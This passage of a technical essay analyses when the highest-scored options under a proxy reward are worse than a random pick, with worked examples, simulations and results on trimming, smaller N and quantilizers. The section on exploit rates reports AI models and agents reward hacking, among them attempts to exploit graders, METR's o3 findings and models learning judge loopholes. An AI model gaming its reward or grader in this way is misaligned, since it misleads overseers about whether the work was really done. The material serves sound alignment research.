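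Conversely, theory can guarantee a decline that starts too late to matter. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N for N up to 65,536, with 100 trials per setting. True value was either normal or Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom, and its standard deviation was twice that of the error, so most of the variation in scores was real. With normal error, the winner's true value kept rising up to the largest N. They also paired each kind of true value with three heavy-tailed errors, log-normal and Student-t with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. In five of these six combinations, the winner's true value started to decline after somewhere between 100 and 1,000 draws. In the sixth, where the error had 5 degrees of freedom and true value had 10, it peaked only near the largest N. The gap between the tail indices there is 5, far more than the theorem requires, but almost nobody draws enough candidates for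 the decline to matter.

They also tried a Lévy-distributed error (tail index ½), which is so heavy-tailed that best-of-N never did noticeably better than a random pick. Discarding the few highest-scored options would make little difference here, because large errors reach far down the ranking.

Gui and colleagues reran their simulations with true value normally distributed instead of bounded. With up to 512 draws, the winner's average true value clearly declined in 17 of 54 combinations of error type and correlation, compared with 24 of 54 when value was bounded. A normal tail is lighter than any Student-t tail, so by Theorem 5 all the Student-t cases eventually decline. Removing the upper limit on value pushed some of those declines beyond 512 draws.

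### Choosing for reliability

When a − b is less than 1, the case for keeping the highest-scored options depends on a small number of enormous successes. It holds for someone who cares about the average result, such as an investor who can make hundreds of small bets. Someone who can choose only once, or for whom an option a thousand times better than good is worth little more than a good one, should look at the probability of an acceptable result instead.

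Suppose true value has tail index 2.5 and the error has tail index 2, as in the third row of the table, and the chooser needs an option worth at least 10.

| Score | Chance of being worth at least 10 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.3% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 24% | 5.6 |
| 100 | 12% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 125 |

The average value keeps rising with the score, but the chance of an acceptable option peaks at about one in four for scores between 15 and 20, then falls back toward that of a random pick. Half of the options that score 10,000 are worth less than about 1.3. Given the same scorer and options, a chooser who wants reliability should discard the highest-scored options, while one who wants the highest average should keep them.

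The condition is also easier to meet for the reliable chooser. The chance that an extreme score reflects an extreme true value goes to zero whenever a is larger than b, by any amount. The gap needs to be more than 1 only for people who count an option worth 10,000 as a thousand times better than one worth 10.

Kwa and colleagues use stock trading as an example of a goal where extremes matter. A trading system should earn reward in proportion to profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward, the system has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account, although these may decide whether the trader makes money. Kwa and colleagues contrast this with Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. That can be harmless because the points were never exactly what the researchers wanted. Limiting a heavy-tailed measure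 is therefore safest when its extremes have little to do with the real goal.

### Which tail is heavier in practice?

Nobody has measured the tail of true value for open-ended tasks such as research proposals. In a 2024 forum discussion of the theorems, one commenter expected the tails of true value and reward error to be extremely heavy, and about equally so. If that is right, a substantial share of the highest-scored options are truly excellent, and discarding them would lose a lot of value.

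One of the researchers who proved the theorems replied that error is probably heavier-tailed by default, for two reasons. First, Goodhart's law is very common in real life, and most measures work only because people notice when they stop tracking the goal and fix them. Second, systems that learn by trial and error often find ways to get very high rewards without doing the task. The researcher added that errors might be smaller than differences in true value if the reward model is as capable as the system it scores and keeps receiving new data.

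These reasons make it plausible that large errors are common, but they don't show that a exceeds b by more than 1. In the power-law case, discarding the highest-scored options raises the average only if that condition holds. The same observations would also fit an error tail that is only somewhat heavier, in which case keeping those options would still be better.

The observations may not come from heavy tails. Another commenter thought that measures more often fail because their errors depend on what they are measuring. For example, an expert who usually judges proposals well may badly misjudge one written to manipulate experts. Such errors are concentrated on particular kinds of bad options. Yano and colleagues show that this kind of dependence can do damage even when scores are normally distributed. If scores vary more among incorrect answers than among correct ones, best-of-N with enough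 draws almost always picks an incorrect answer, even when correct answers score higher on average. Both sides of the forum exchange doubted that errors are independent of what is being measured. According to the reply, if they aren't, the result depends mostly on how good the options with extreme errors are.

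## Can the top be worse than a random pick?

It can, if errors are larger on bad options than on good ones, even when every error is normally distributed.

### When wrong answers have noisier scores

Suppose again that half of all answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). Errors are normally distributed with mean zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. This could happen if right answers to a problem resemble one another, while wrong ones range from obvious nonsense to polished arguments with one hidden mistake.

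An answer that scores 1.3 is right 70% of the time. Above that score the chance falls, to 45% at 3, 14% at 4 and 1.5% at 5. Scores this high are easy to find, since about one answer in 83 scores above 4.

| Number of draws | Chance that the top scorer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

With 1,000 draws, about 500 answers are right, yet best-of-N almost always returns a wrong one. Discarding every answer that scores above 1.7 and taking the best of the rest would give a right answer 69% of the time, even though no error in this example has a heavy tail.

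Gui and colleagues prove a general version, which they call "scale beats shift". They assume that true value is bounded and that the error on an option worth v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v), which varies continuously with v. If one value level has the largest σ, the average true value of options with score s approaches that level as s grows, and so does the average true value of the best-of-N winner as N grows. If that level is below the overall average, then for large enough N the winner is worse on average than a random pick.

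The reason is visible in the logarithm of the score's density among options worth v:

−s² / (2σ(v)²) + s·v / σ(v)² + terms that don't grow with s.

At high scores the first term dominates, and it depends on the true value v only through σ(v). The second term depends on v directly, but it grows with s instead of s². If σ is the same for every v, as with independent normal error, the first term is the same for all options and the second term favours the best ones. The top is therefore always good in that case.

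Noise that grows toward both extremes of value can be harmless. Suppose the error is proportional to v, so that options far from zero have the noisiest scores. If the worst option is further from zero than the best one, best-of-N converges on the worst. If the two are equally far from zero, their scores are equally noisy, and the second term favours the best.

Gui and colleagues also simulated noise that varied with true value. True values were spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73, and the noise was about 7.4 times as large at one end of the range as at the other. They tested six correlations between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95, and picked the highest-scored of up to 512 draws. When the best options had the noisiest scores, the average true value of the pick was highest at 512 draws for all six correlations. When the worst options had the noisiest scores, that average rose and then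 fell for four of the correlations, peaking at 4, 6, 12 and 32 draws as the correlation increased from 0.5 to 0.8.

The largest of the four falls in the winner's average value was 1.939. No option is worth more than 1.73, so the winner at 512 draws must have averaged below −0.2, which is worse than a random pick's average of 0. The smallest fall was 0.600, at a correlation of 0.8, where the scorer still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, no decline appeared within 512 draws, although the theorem implies that one must eventually occur.

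### A contest between two tails

If a share p of answers is right, N draws contain about Np right answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones, which compete for the top score as Yano and colleagues describe. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Majority of the Bests* that on hard questions, the base policy produces fewer right answers and the reward model is also less likely to distinguish them from wrong ones.

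The highest of m normal scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). The mean scores of right and wrong answers therefore matter most when there are few draws, and their standard deviations matter most when there are many. Picking the higher-scored of two answers beats picking one at random if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. For normal scores, that means right answers have the higher mean.

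The two comparisons give four patterns, which Khalaf and colleagues also list. The last column is the share of cases in Yano and colleagues' data on real reward models that met each pair of conditions.

| Accuracy as N grows | Higher average score | More variable scores | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Right answers | Right answers | 18% |
| Rises, then falls | Right answers | Wrong answers | 71% |
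| Falls, then rises | Wrong answers | Right answers | 1% |
| Falls throughout | Wrong answers | Wrong answers | 10% |

In simulations with normal scores and between 5% and 50% of answers right, accuracy followed the predicted pattern in all four situations.

The second row is the one where discarding might help, and there it matters when the fall begins. Write μc and σc for the mean and standard deviation of right answers' scores, and μw and σw for those of wrong answers. Setting the two approximate maxima equal,

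μc + σc√(2 ln N) = μw + σw√(2 ln N),

and solving for N gives the turnover scale

N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, N* is e², or about 7 draws. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is e⁸, or about 3,000. If they differ by 0.1, it is about 5 · 10²¹, which nobody would ever reach. Halving the difference in standard deviations raises N* to the fourth power, so a small mistake in estimating either one can change the answer completely.

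The best number of draws is also smaller than N*, because N* approximates the point where the wrong answers' top score catches up with the right answers', and accuracy starts to fall before that. Suppose right answers have a standard deviation of 1 and half of all answers are right. With a spread difference of 0.5, the best number of draws is 5, close to the N* of 7. With a difference of 0.25, the best number is about 30, while N* is 3,000. Accuracy in that case peaks at 74% and falls to 63% by 3,000 draws. Yano and colleagues, who use N* in a rule for when to stop drawing, found that it agreed well with the observed peak in their simulations, but the agreement evidently depends on the settings.

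### How often do wrong answers win?

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. The problems came from three maths benchmarks and one programming benchmark, and six reward models scored the answers.

Three sets of maths answers were scored by each reward model, and right answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of set and model. Wrong answers had the higher variance in 16, and both exceptions involved the same reward model. These figures pool many problems, so some of the variance could reflect differences between problems. The shares in the table of four patterns are better evidence because they compare right and wrong answers to the same problem. In 71% of cases, the wrong answers had a lower mean but a larger spread, which is the condition for an eventual fall.

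For each of the four reward models with full results, accuracy over all problems rose steadily between 32 and 8,192 draws. With the smallest model, it rose from 32.6% to 37.3%. With the same model, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7% on problems the researchers picked because accuracy fell on them. That drop shows how severe the damage can be, but not how common it is.

The gap between 71% and the rising totals has at least two possible explanations. One is that the turnover can lie far beyond 8,192 draws if the two spreads are similar. The other is that unusually low scores on wrong answers increase the variance, but only unusually high ones can harm best-of-N. In 12 of the 18 combinations, wrong answers' scores were skewed toward the low end. The normal approximation was also often poor. On one set of answers, a normal curve fitted the wrong answers' scores acceptably for fewer than a quarter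 of problems under at least four of the six reward models.

### Errors that average zero are not enough

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote showing that the top isn't always safe when errors average zero at every level of true value. This condition is weaker than independence and means that the scorer has no systematic bias for or against any kind of option.

True value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the scorer rates all other options perfectly. Among options scoring above t, mediocre ones with large errors outnumber excellent ones as t grows, so the average true value stays bounded. It would grow without limit if the errors were normal and independent of value. An option that scores 4 is about 150 times as likely to be worth between −1 and 1 as to be worth 4.

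The footnote gives the limit as 0, the average of all options, but it should be 1. All errors within the middle band have the same spread, so the band's best options, worth just under 1, still get the highest scores. The example still works, because the average value of the top-scored options stops at 1 when it could have grown without bound. If the noisy band instead runs from −2 to −1, that average tends to −1, which is worse than a random pick.

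Equal error variance at every level of true value doesn't guarantee that the top-scored options are good either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors have mean zero and the same variance at every level, yet the average true value of options scoring above a cut-off goes to minus infinity as the cut-off rises. True values range from 0 downward without limit, and the errors follow a power law whose tail index falls from 4 for the best options toward 3 as options get worse. A lower tail index makes extreme errors more common even when the variance is the same, so worse options are more likely to have them.

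In a less artificial example from the same paper, the researchers drew 100,000 settings for a simulated recommendation algorithm whose users' tastes drift toward whatever it shows them. The proxy score assumed that tastes drift more slowly than they actually did. Proxy score and true value had a correlation of 0.8 across all settings, but the highest-scoring setting had a true value of 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539.

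### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang define weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law by the correlation between score and true value among the top-scored options. This correlation goes to about zero in the weak form and becomes negative in the strong form.

Power-law errors can make the correlation between score and value negative among the top options, even when the errors are independent of value. If the tail index is a, errors above x exceed it by x / (a − 1) on average. Suppose a is 3, the cut-off score is 10, and right answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0. To pass, a right answer needs an error of at least 9, and the average error among those that pass is 13.5. A wrong answer needs an error of at least 10, and the average is 15. The wrong answers that pass therefore have a higher average score than the right ones, 15 against 14.5. With this tail index, the correlation among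 the top options can be as low as −½ even for a scorer that is almost perfect overall.

When value is bounded and error is independent, the negative correlation fades as the cut-off rises, and the highest-scored options are still no worse than a random pick.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and uses stricter definitions. The law is strong only if the average true value of the highest-scored options falls to the lowest possible level, and weak if it merely stays below the maximum. The paper adds a benign form, in which the correlation fades but true value still goes to its maximum.

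Their first case is benign. Value and error are jointly normal, possibly correlated, and value has the larger variance. The average true value of options with a given score is then a straight line with slope

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(S),

which is positive, so higher scores always mean better options on average. This doesn't conflict with the result of Gui and colleagues. In a jointly normal distribution, the average error can change with true value, but its spread can't. Under joint normality, discarding the top is never the right remedy. If the slope is positive, discarding loses value, and if it is negative, the scorer ranks options backwards from top to bottom.

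In their second case, true value is exponential with an average of 1, and the error follows a power law but tends to be larger for options with lower true value. As the score cut-off rises, the average true value of the options above it falls to 0, the lowest possible value. If the error were independent of true value, the average would return to 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that this fall is faster when the error has a lighter tail, but they compare tails at the same score cut-off, which far fewer options pass when the tail is light. In their model, the share of options above a high cut-off shrinks at the same rate as the average true value of those options. Far enough up the ranking, the top share q of options therefore has an average true value of about q, whatever the tail index. Best-of-N depends only on ranks, so the weight of the tail makes almost no difference to it in this case.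 The top options have low true value because the large errors go to the options with the least value.

### Which options produce the extreme scores?

Discarding can therefore help even without a heavy error tail. In the first example of this section, it raised accuracy from 0.3% to 69% with only normally distributed errors.

Heavy-tailed error isn't sufficient either. Suppose right answers have the Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom, while wrong answers have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Half of all errors then come from a heavy-tailed distribution, and the tail index is 3, as in the case where a top scorer among 100,000 was right barely more than half the time. But here an answer that scores 2 is right 79% of the time, one that scores 3 is right 94% of the time, and one that scores 5 is almost certainly right, so discarding the top would only lose good answers.

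For answers that are right or wrong, one ratio settles the matter with no assumption about the errors at all. Gui and colleagues write the odds that an answer with score s is right as

(odds before seeing the score) × p₁(s) / p₀(s),

where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the score among right and wrong answers. Discarding can help only if the ratio p₁/p₀ falls near the top. Where the ratio is below 1, answers with that score are worse than a random pick. Independence with a heavy-tailed error is the special case where the ratio goes back to 1.

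How the top scores relate to true value therefore depends on the upper tails of the scores at different levels of true value. The most extreme scores come from the level with the heaviest upper tail. If the tails have the same shape, they come from the level with the largest spread, and true value matters only if the spreads are equal too. Overall correlation and the share of pairs ranked correctly mostly describe ordinary options, so a scorer that ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly could still fail among the highest-scored options.

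Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence occurs in practice. Earlier experiments found that true value falls when a system optimises too hard against a reward model, yet the open reward models Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. Light-tailed error that is independent of value can't cause such a fall, so they think the outputs with the largest errors probably also have features that make them bad.

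## How much should be discarded, and is it better than drawing fewer options?

The value curve Q(u) determines both how much to discard and whether drawing fewer options would do better. Discarding the highest-scored options or changing the number drawn, N, affects the result only by changing which part of the curve the choice comes from.

### The average after dropping the top k

Suppose someone draws N options, discards the k with the highest scores and keeps the best of the rest. For the kept option to lie at quantile u, one draw has to land at u, k draws have to land above it and the other N − k − 1 below it. Each draw lands above u with probability 1 − u and below it with probability u. There are N! / (k! · (N − k − 1)!) ways to assign these roles to the draws, so the quantile of the kept option has density

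[N! / (k! · (N − k − 1)!)] · u^(N−k−1) · (1 − u)^k.

This is the Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, whose average is (N − k) / (N + 1). The average true value of the kept option, A(N, k), is the integral of Q(u) times this density from u = 0 to u = 1. When k = 0, the density is N · u^(N−1), which gives the formula for best-of-N.

With 1,000 draws, the winner's quantile averages 0.999. Dropping the top 100 lowers the average to 0.899, with a standard deviation of only about 0.01. Trimming a large batch is therefore nearly the same as choosing an option from a selected point on the value curve.

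### When another draw hurts

Gui and colleagues derive a formula for what one more draw adds:

A(N + 1, 0) − A(N, 0) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new draw changes the choice only if it outscores the current winner. If it does, the average true value changes by the difference in Q between their two quantiles. The weight u^N · (1 − u) is the probability that the N earlier draws all fall below u and the new one falls above it. This weight is never negative, so an extra draw can lower the average only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = N / (N + 1), so the effect of the eleventh draw depends mostly on the curve near the 91st percentile, and the effect of the thousandth depends mostly on the curve near the 99.9th.

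If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the average true value of best-of-N also has at most one peak as N grows. Someone who knows the curve can then stop at the first N where another draw no longer helps. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that this average changes direction at most as often as Q does.

Khalaf and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for any bounded true value, the average changes direction at most once as more options are drawn. A simple example contradicts this. Suppose options are worth 1 if their proxy score is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. The average true value of the winner is 0.49 with one draw, 0.92 with five, about 0.06 with 500 and almost 1 with 100,000. Their four patterns therefore don't cover every case, and a fall in the average doesn't show that it will keep falling.

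The same reasoning applies to scorers that give only a few distinct scores. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) derives the exact formula for a checker that scores answers to causal-reasoning problems in whole numbers from 0 to 6. With many draws, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest score that ever occurs. If answers that score 6 are right less often than answers that score 5, extra draws help less, even when the checker ranks answers well overall. Discarding a few top answers may do nothing in that case. If 5% of answers score 6, a batch of 1,000 contains about 50 of them, and discarding ten still leaves about 40.

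### Dropping the winner or drawing one fewer

Trimming and drawing fewer options are closely related. Suppose someone has N scored options and deletes one at random. With probability 1/N the deleted option is the winner, and the runner-up takes its place. Otherwise the winner stays. The remaining options are just N − 1 ordinary draws, so

A(N − 1, 0) = (1 − 1/N) · A(N, 0) + (1/N) · A(N, 1).

Rearranging this gives

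A(N, 1) − A(N, 0) = N · [A(N − 1, 0) − A(N, 0)].

So discarding the winner helps exactly when the Nth draw lowered the winner's average true quality, and its effect is N times that of drawing one fewer option. In the Student-t example with 3 degrees of freedom, the winner among 100 answers is right 66% of the time and the runner-up 70%. Discarding the winner therefore improves accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while drawing 99 answers instead of 100 would improve it by only about 0.04 points.

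The same argument covers larger reductions. Drawing m options is equivalent to drawing N and keeping m of them at random. The highest-scored of those m is sometimes ranked first among all N, sometimes second and sometimes lower. The average true value of best-of-m is therefore a weighted average of A(N, 0), A(N, 1), A(N, 2) and so on. An average can't exceed its largest term, so for any value curve there is some k for which dropping the top k of N does at least as well as best-of-m.

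If the chooser knows the right k, trimming a larger batch can always match a smaller N, and usually beat it. But trimming requires more draws, and with a badly chosen k it can do much worse than a smaller N.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

The table shows how often the chosen answer is right in the Student-t example.

| Draws | Best-of-N | Drop the top 1 | Drop the top 9 | Drop the top 10% |
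|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 61% | 68% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 55% | 59% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 52% | 54% | 76% |

Dropping the nine highest-scored answers works well with 100 draws, but most of the benefit is gone by 100,000 draws. Those nine are then only the top 0.009% of the batch, and the next answer down is still in the part of the ranking where scores carry almost no information. Dropping a fixed share q avoids this because, as the number of draws N grows, the chosen answer's quantile approaches 1 − q and accuracy approaches Q(1 − q).

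For power-law error with tail index a, we can calculate how much a fixed number helps. When value is bounded and error is independent of it, the advantage over a random pick near the top of the ranking is roughly proportional to (1 − u)^(1/a). Averaging this over the Beta distribution shows that with many draws, dropping k options multiplies the advantage of best-of-N by

Γ(k + 1 + 1/a) / [Γ(k + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/a)],

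where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The ratio equals the product of (1 + 1/(ja)) for j from 1 to k. With a = 3, dropping the first option multiplies the advantage by 4/3, dropping the second by another 7/6, and dropping the third by another 10/9. Nine options together multiply it by about 2.4. (At 1,000 draws the actual factor is about 2.2, because the formula is exact only in the limit.) With a = 1 the factor for nine options is 10, and with a = 5 it is only 1.7.

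The factor doesn't depend on N, but the advantage it multiplies shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/a). When a = 3, drawing 1,000 times as many answers cuts the advantage by a factor of ten, and still dropping only nine answers can't offset that loss. k has to grow in proportion to N to keep the advantage from shrinking.

Discarding a fixed share of the options still requires choosing the right share. Ten percent works here because the curve peaks close to the 90th percentile. With a very large batch, dropping either 1% or 30% would give about 68% accuracy, and dropping half would give 50%, no better than a random pick.

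### How good is a smaller N?

In this example, best-of-N is most accurate at 11 draws, where it is only three percentage points less accurate than drawing 1,000 answers and discarding the top 100. Discarding can achieve most of that gain with far fewer than 1,000 draws. Choosing the second-highest-scored of 20 answers gives 74% accuracy, and discarding the top ten of 100 gives 75%.

Best-of-11 does slightly worse because its picks are more spread out around the peak of the curve. About 10% of the time it picks an answer from the top 1% of scores, and 31% of the time it picks one from below the 90th percentile. Trimming 100 of 1,000 nearly always picks one between the 87th and 93rd percentiles. But trimming takes 989 more answers to gain three points of accuracy, which is a poor trade when each answer costs money.

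Gui and colleagues also explain why the best N depends mostly on the tail index. If the error has a degrees of freedom, the value curve starts to fall at a score near √a times the error's scale. The effect of an extra draw depends mostly on the curve near the N / (N + 1) quantile, so the best N should be close to one divided by the probability that an error exceeds that score. For one, three and five degrees of freedom, this gives 4, 11 and 26, close to the exact values of 5, 11 and 22 to 24. When the errors are large compared with the range of true values, the same calculation suggests trimming roughly the top 25%, 9% and 4% of a large batch.

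To find the best N for any value curve, Khalaf and colleagues set the derivative of the best-of-N integral to zero:

∫ Q(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this numerically. It needs a sample of options whose true values are known, or that a much better scorer has rated. The same sample could be used to choose k. In a few cases, choosing a cap on N using labelled data has also improved results on new data.

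To avoid needing labels, Yano and colleagues fit a mixture of two normal curves to the scores and treat the curve with the higher mean as the right answers. They stop drawing when the estimated turnover scale suggests that wrong answers will soon be selected. This works only if the higher curve represents right answers. It could instead represent a cluster of wrong answers with very high scores, and the rule would then keep drawing.

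Drawing few options also limits the loss from errors in the top scores. Suppose two scorers have the same value curve except in the top share δ of scores. Gui and colleagues show that their best-of-N averages differ by at most the range of true values times 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is never more than N · δ times the range. If a scorer is unreliable only in its top 0.1%, this can lower the average true value by at most 1% of that range with ten draws, but by up to 63% with 1,000.

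*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds a similar limit for a verifier that only accepts or rejects each answer. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one correct answer exceeds its success rate by at most N times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. When N is small, the verifier therefore does almost as well as one that never accepts wrong answers. As N grows, accuracy levels off rather than falling, so a smaller N saves money but doesn't improve accuracy.

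### When a few outputs fool the scorer

The difference between trimming and a smaller N can be much larger if the value curve drops suddenly. Khalaf and colleagues built such a case from 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy score equalled the true value up to a cut-off, above which higher scores meant lower true value. As N grew, the average true value of best-of-N rose and then fell. Discarding exactly the share of responses above the cut-off would have left the rest perfectly ranked.

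A simpler model makes the numbers easy to calculate. Suppose a share ε of outputs are exploits, which score higher than every honest output but are worth 0. The scorer ranks honest outputs perfectly, and an honest output's true value is the share of other honest outputs that it beats. Best-of-N picks an honest output only if all N draws are honest, and the best of N honest outputs beats N / (N + 1) of the others on average. The average true value of best-of-N is therefore

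(1 − ε)^N · N / (N + 1),

which is highest when N is close to 1/√ε.

If each option has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit, best-of-1,000 picks an exploit 63% of the time. With the ten highest-scored options discarded, an exploit can win only if the batch contains at least eleven, which happens about once in 100 million batches. If the chance is 2% per option, the batch contains 20 exploits on average and at least eleven 99% of the time, so discarding ten almost never helps.

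| Rule | Average true value, 0.1% exploits | Average true value, 2% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.37 | almost 0 |
| Best-of-31 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Draw 1,000, drop 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Draw 1,000, drop 30 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Discarding enough of the highest-scored options gives the best result in both columns. Discarding 30 when ten would have been enough lowers the result by only 0.02, but discarding ten when exploits make up 2% of outputs loses nearly all of it. Drawing fewer options does moderately well in both cases, so it is safer for someone who has little idea how common exploits are.

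The discarded share has to exceed the exploited share by some margin, because the number of exploits varies between batches. At an exploit rate of 2%, dropping exactly 20 of 1,000 options still leaves an exploit on top 44% of the time, while dropping 30 does so about 1% of the time. Larger batches need a smaller margin as a share of batch size. Discarding a fixed number regardless of batch size also fails. At an exploit rate of 0.1%, dropping ten almost never leaves an exploit on top with 1,000 draws, but does so 42% of the time with 10,000. Discarding a small share isn't practical with very small batches, since 1% of 50 options is half an option.

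### How common are exploits?

Measured rates of exploitation differ so much that no single discard share would be safe everywhere. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, looked for 14 known tricks in maths answers from a small language model, such as a lone bracket that some automated judges accept as correct. Only 19 of 174,760 answers, about one in 9,200, used any of them. At that rate, discarding the top-scored 1% would be far more than enough.

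Exploit rates are higher among *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an attempt to exploit the grading, and one model's rate was 5.3%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. None of these studies selected the best of many attempts, so they show how common exploits can be in a batch, but not how often best-of-N would choose one.

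An exploit attempt matters for trimming only if it raises the score. In *OWE-Bench*, only eight of the 38 attempts earned any reward, or about 0.3% of all trials. In the simple model, discarding the ten highest-scored of 1,000 options would leave an exploit on top about 75% of the time at the 1.3% rate of all attempts, but almost never at the 0.3% rate of rewarded ones.

Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often a model produces a trick by how often the judge accepts it. They then trained models with the judge's verdict as the only reward. In the 12 main runs where a model learned to exploit the judge, the trick with the highest product always took hold first, whereas the trick the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six. As training continued, the successful trick could make up most of the model's outputs, in which case a discard share chosen before training would be far too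 small.

Exploit rates can also vary greatly between tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests this may be because the model could see the entire scoring function in the second set. If every option is an exploit, neither trimming nor a smaller N can help. An average exploit rate of 2% could mean 2% on every task, where discarding the top 3% of a large batch would remove the exploits, or 100% on one task in fifty, where no cut would help.

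### What an unnecessary cut costs

If errors are normal and independent of true value, any trimming loses value on average. When true value is normal too, an option's expected advantage over a random pick is proportional to how far its score lies above the mean, so the fraction of that advantage lost to trimming doesn't depend on how noisy the scorer is. With 1,000 draws, dropping the top option loses 9% of the advantage, dropping the top nine loses 28%, and dropping the top 10% loses 61%. With the top 10% dropped, the chosen option is about as good as the highest-scored of six draws, even though the chooser generated and scored 1,000.

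For answers that are either right or wrong, the next table compares how much trimming hurts under normal error (standard deviation 1) with how much it helps under the Student-t error.

| Rule | Right under Student-t error | Right under normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 58% | 97% |
| Draw 1,000, drop 1 | 61% | 96% |
| Draw 1,000, drop 9 | 68% | 93% |
| Draw 1,000, drop 100 | 76% | 81% |
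| Best-of-11 | 73% | 84% |

How many options to discard depends on how likely the scorer's error is to be Student-t rather than normal. Dropping nine gains about ten percentage points if the error is Student-t and loses about four if it is normal, so it is better than dropping none if the chance of Student-t error is above roughly 30%. Dropping 100 gains about 17 points or loses about 16, so that chance must be close to one half or higher. Dropping nine is therefore easier to justify when the error type is uncertain, though it captures only part of the possible gain. Best-of-11 does slightly worse than dropping 100 if the error is Student-t and slightly better if it is normal, and it needs about one percent of the draws.

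### A fixed share or a fixed score limit?

One clear advantage of truncating at a fixed score, rather than trimming a fixed share of the batch, is that the amount removed adjusts to the number of exploits. If every exploit scores above 10 and no honest output does, a limit of 10 removes all the exploits, whether they make up 0.1% or 20% of the batch.

But a score of 10 may not mean the same thing for every prompt, because many reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that this training leaves the overall level of scores for each prompt undetermined. Adding 2 to every score on one prompt doesn't affect best-of-N or trimming by rank, but it can change which answers a fixed score limit removes.

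Suppose someone draws 1,000 answers under the Student-t error and drops those scoring above the ideal limit of 2.3. The highest-scoring remaining answer is right about 76% of the time. On a prompt where the reward model adds 2 to every score, the same limit removes every answer that would have scored above 0.3 without the shift. The highest-scoring remaining answer is then right only 44% of the time, which is worse than a random pick. On a prompt where the reward model subtracts 2, the limit removes too few answers, and accuracy is about 71%. Dropping the top 10% of answers instead gives 76% in all three cases.

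Score differences between prompts can also reflect real differences in answer quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had six reward models select the highest-scored 30% from a pool of answers to many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score first, estimated from separate answers, made the selected answers worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts therefore had higher scores partly because their answers were better, and a single limit for all prompts would discard many of those good answers. When choosing among answers to one prompt, a limit set relative to that prompt's typical score avoids this problem and can still remove more options when more of them have extreme scores.

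## Why do quantilizers keep the top, and what does cutting it cost?

A *quantilizer* ranks everything the base policy might produce by proxy score and picks at random from the top share q, in the base policy's proportions, instead of trying to find the best option. With q = 10%, it can be approximated by drawing 1,000 answers from the base policy and picking one at random from the 100 highest-scored. The very highest-scored answers can still be picked, even though their scores are the least informative when errors have heavy tails.

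Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization for AI agents while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. In its example, an AI has to win money on the stock market but isn't told to avoid causing a crash. If its base policy imitates human traders, who very rarely cause crashes, a quantilizer will rarely cause one either, and a short proof shows how rarely.

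### A limit on harm from any source

Let p(a) be the base policy's probability of producing option a, and P(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. Each option in the top share q becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. Options tied at the boundary share the remaining probability, which makes each at most 1/q times as likely. Every other option gets probability zero, so P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every option.

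Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a).

The last sum is the base policy's average harm, so a top-10% quantilizer causes at most ten times as much harm on average as the base policy, and a top-1% quantilizer at most 100 times as much. This holds wherever the harmful options are in the ranking, even if nobody knows what the harm is. If the base policy causes a crash once in a million trades, the top-10% quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000.

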